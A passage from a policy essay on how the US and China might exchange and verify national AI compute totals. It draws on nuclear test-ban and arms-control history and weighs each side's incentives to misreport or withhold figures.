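Daley warns that even a series of aggregate figures can reveal, for instance, the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computers. Quarterly national totals are probably too coarse to reveal much about one laboratory, but they could show whether export controls were working. If China's reported additions fell from 400,000 H100e in one quarter to 150,000 in the next, Washington would have good reason to think its latest restrictions had worked and to add more.

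Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came close to meeting it. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a Soviet plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

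For a compute total, the sealed chip register described earlier would show a verifier only the chips it had drawn at random. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, according to Daley, but nobody has shown that a whole system can protect sensitive information from a hostile state. An agreement also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining declared figures with satellite images and trade records.

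### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks that ended in 1963 show how hard it can be to agree on how much checking is enough. In August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections after the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, proposing two or three inspections a year.

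Khrushchev seems to have expected the United States to accept. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) explained that there had been a misunderstanding: Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had mentioned two to four inspections, but the negotiator said he had only ever said eight to ten. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on the way to a site, and acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur close to a secret defence installation.

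By the spring the Americans had come down to seven inspections. In a joint letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that a further obstacle was the order of negotiation, since Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West wanted to settle most of the procedures first. They suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. An April newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

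The science did not settle whether there should be three or seven inspections a year. Suppose instruments recorded 20 unexplained tremors in a year, and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of including it, and seven would have a 35% chance. Choosing between them still requires a judgment about what chance of detection would deter a cheat, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

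Opponents of a nuclear test ban also used real technical doubts to argue against it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, and opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it.

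In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American negotiator Harriman reported that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away. The two sides then agreed on a ban that left out underground tests.

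Governments that exchange compute totals could have the same argument about how large a hidden reserve the checks must be able to find. They could also borrow the idea of a pooled quota. If a verifier were allowed 1,200 chip checks a year instead of 300 each quarter, it could make 100 in a quiet quarter and 600 after a suspicious one.

### China's reasons to misreport

An honest Chinese total would include smuggled chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) used Epoch's estimate of how many chips had been smuggled to argue for tighter export controls. His case would be stronger if China declared more chips than its factories and legal imports could explain. A high total could also reduce China's chip imports under the House committee's proposed limit. A low total would avoid both problems, and might make an attack on China's AI projects seem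 less urgent.

China also has reasons to exaggerate. State media already present the official figure as a world ranking, and a large total could attract customers for Chinese AI or discourage a rival from starting a confrontation. It might also weaken American support for export controls. Feith treats Chinese companies' complaints about chip shortages as evidence that the controls are working, and a large total would suggest the opposite. Exaggerating could backfire, though, because Congress might try to close gaps in the controls.

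American analysts could not correct a false figure by adding or subtracting a standard amount, since they would not know whether Beijing had raised or lowered it. They could, however, check it against the total published by China's industry ministry, which is equal to 2.6 million H100e for September 2026. If Beijing privately declared 1.5 million for the same date, it would have to explain why its own ministry was wrong or had counted differently. Beijing could also report a wrong figure by mistake, since it probably has no full record of smuggled chips.

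### America's reasons to stay silent

Feith calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" and wants American policy to preserve the US lead. A government that agrees with him has little reason to help Beijing measure that lead. An exact figure could help Chinese planners decide how much to spend on catching up.

American companies already publish so much that China can estimate total US compute fairly well, so the United States would probably learn more from an exchange than China would. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War. American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they favoured cooperative monitoring, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted it.

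Companies also object that a national total could expose one company's holdings, since a few of them own most of America's compute. Suppose the total is 16 million H100e and a competitor knows that all owners except Google together hold 11 million. The competitor can then work out that Google has 5 million. Rounding the total to the nearest million would still let the competitor estimate Google's holdings to within half a million. Companies might also give the government inaccurate figures, for example to stay below a threshold for regulation. The government might leave out clusters that its intelligence agencies use.

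Either government may also worry about attacks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival might strike American data centers and chip factories to stop a superintelligence project, if it thought it could keep the war limited. A reported total can help an attacker even though it gives no locations. If the United States declared 16 million H100e and Chinese intelligence had located only 14 million, Beijing would learn that it had another 2 million to find.

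The threat of sabotage gives even a peaceful state a motive to understate its compute. It may keep some chips at secret sites so that its AI programme could survive sabotage, much as nuclear powers hide submarines at sea. An honest total would reveal the size of that reserve to its rival.

### Which side has more reason to negotiate

Ferguson (2026), a historian, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China should want arms control now because it is behind. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, but Ferguson thinks waiting that long would be too dangerous for China, because its weakness leaves it open to pre-emptive American action. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found serious flaws in widely used software and, by his estimate, gave the United States at least six months in which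 China had nothing comparable. In May 2026 Anthropic also urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

However, Daley's point about the stronger side still applies. A state that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. If both governments think the American lead will be decisive, China has more reason to seek an agreement and the United States has less. An agreement is more likely if Beijing fears the lead and Washington doubts that it will last.

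Ferguson also sees a financial reason for Washington to negotiate. The United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and he thinks it cannot afford an unlimited arms race. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are calmer.

A state can want its rival to show restraint without wanting to reveal its own strength, which weakens Ferguson's argument as it applies to compute totals. Britain in 1932 and the Soviet Union in 1962 were both weaker than they wished to appear, and both resisted disclosure. China has resisted nuclear talks while its arsenal is much smaller than its rival's. Ferguson shows why Beijing might gain from an agreement, but not that it would accept one that required it to reveal its weaknesses first.

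### Ways to reveal less

Governments could limit what they disclose in several ways, though each would make the exchange less reassuring. The simplest is to report a total without listing sites, but a false total is harder to disprove than a false figure for one site.

Another option is to house the chips that armed forces use to run AI separately from the large training clusters that inspectors would visit, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. They think this would take little effort, although they note that training spread across many sites would make control harder. It would be a larger change for the Pentagon, which buys much of its computing from commercial cloud companies. Separate military sites would also be more obvious targets.

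States would then have to decide whether to count the military chips. If they left them out, the total would omit what a rival fears most. If they included them but allowed no inspections, a military base would be the obvious place to hide a reserve. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a compromise of this kind. It required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that partial transparency may be enough to support a deal, while full transparency may be too dangerous for the inspected state to accept.

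A neutral body could also receive both totals and release only an agreed fact, such as whether one country had more than a quarter of the other's compute. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both governments would have to trust the body. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gives them a reason not to.

States could also begin by reporting only a band, such as 1 to 2 million, 2 to 4 million or 4 to 8 million H100e. In the earlier threshold example, a government with the middle estimate saw a 15% chance that its rival held more than 5 million, and would attack if that chance rose above 20%. If the rival declares 2 to 4 million and the government believes it, the chance falls to zero. If the rival declares 4 to 8 million, the chance rises to about 54% and the government attacks, even if the true stock is 4.5 million and an exact figure would have reassured it.

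Placing a boundary at 5 million would prevent that mistake, but the government would first have to reveal the level that worried it. A rival with slightly more than 5 million would then have a strong incentive to report the lower band. Bands also hide less when states report often. If a stock grows by 17% a quarter and moves from the 2-to-4-million band into the next one between quarterly reports, it must be between 4 million and about 4.7 million.

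A state could also protect itself by delaying its reports. If China reported each total a year late and its stock kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would have about 3.8 million H100e by the time Washington read a declared total of 2 million. The old total would be of little use in a crisis, either to an attacker or to a government seeking reassurance, but analysts could still use it to test their methods. If they had estimated 2.6 million for the same date, and had good reason to believe the declaration, they would know that their method had overestimated by 30% and could correct their current estimate.
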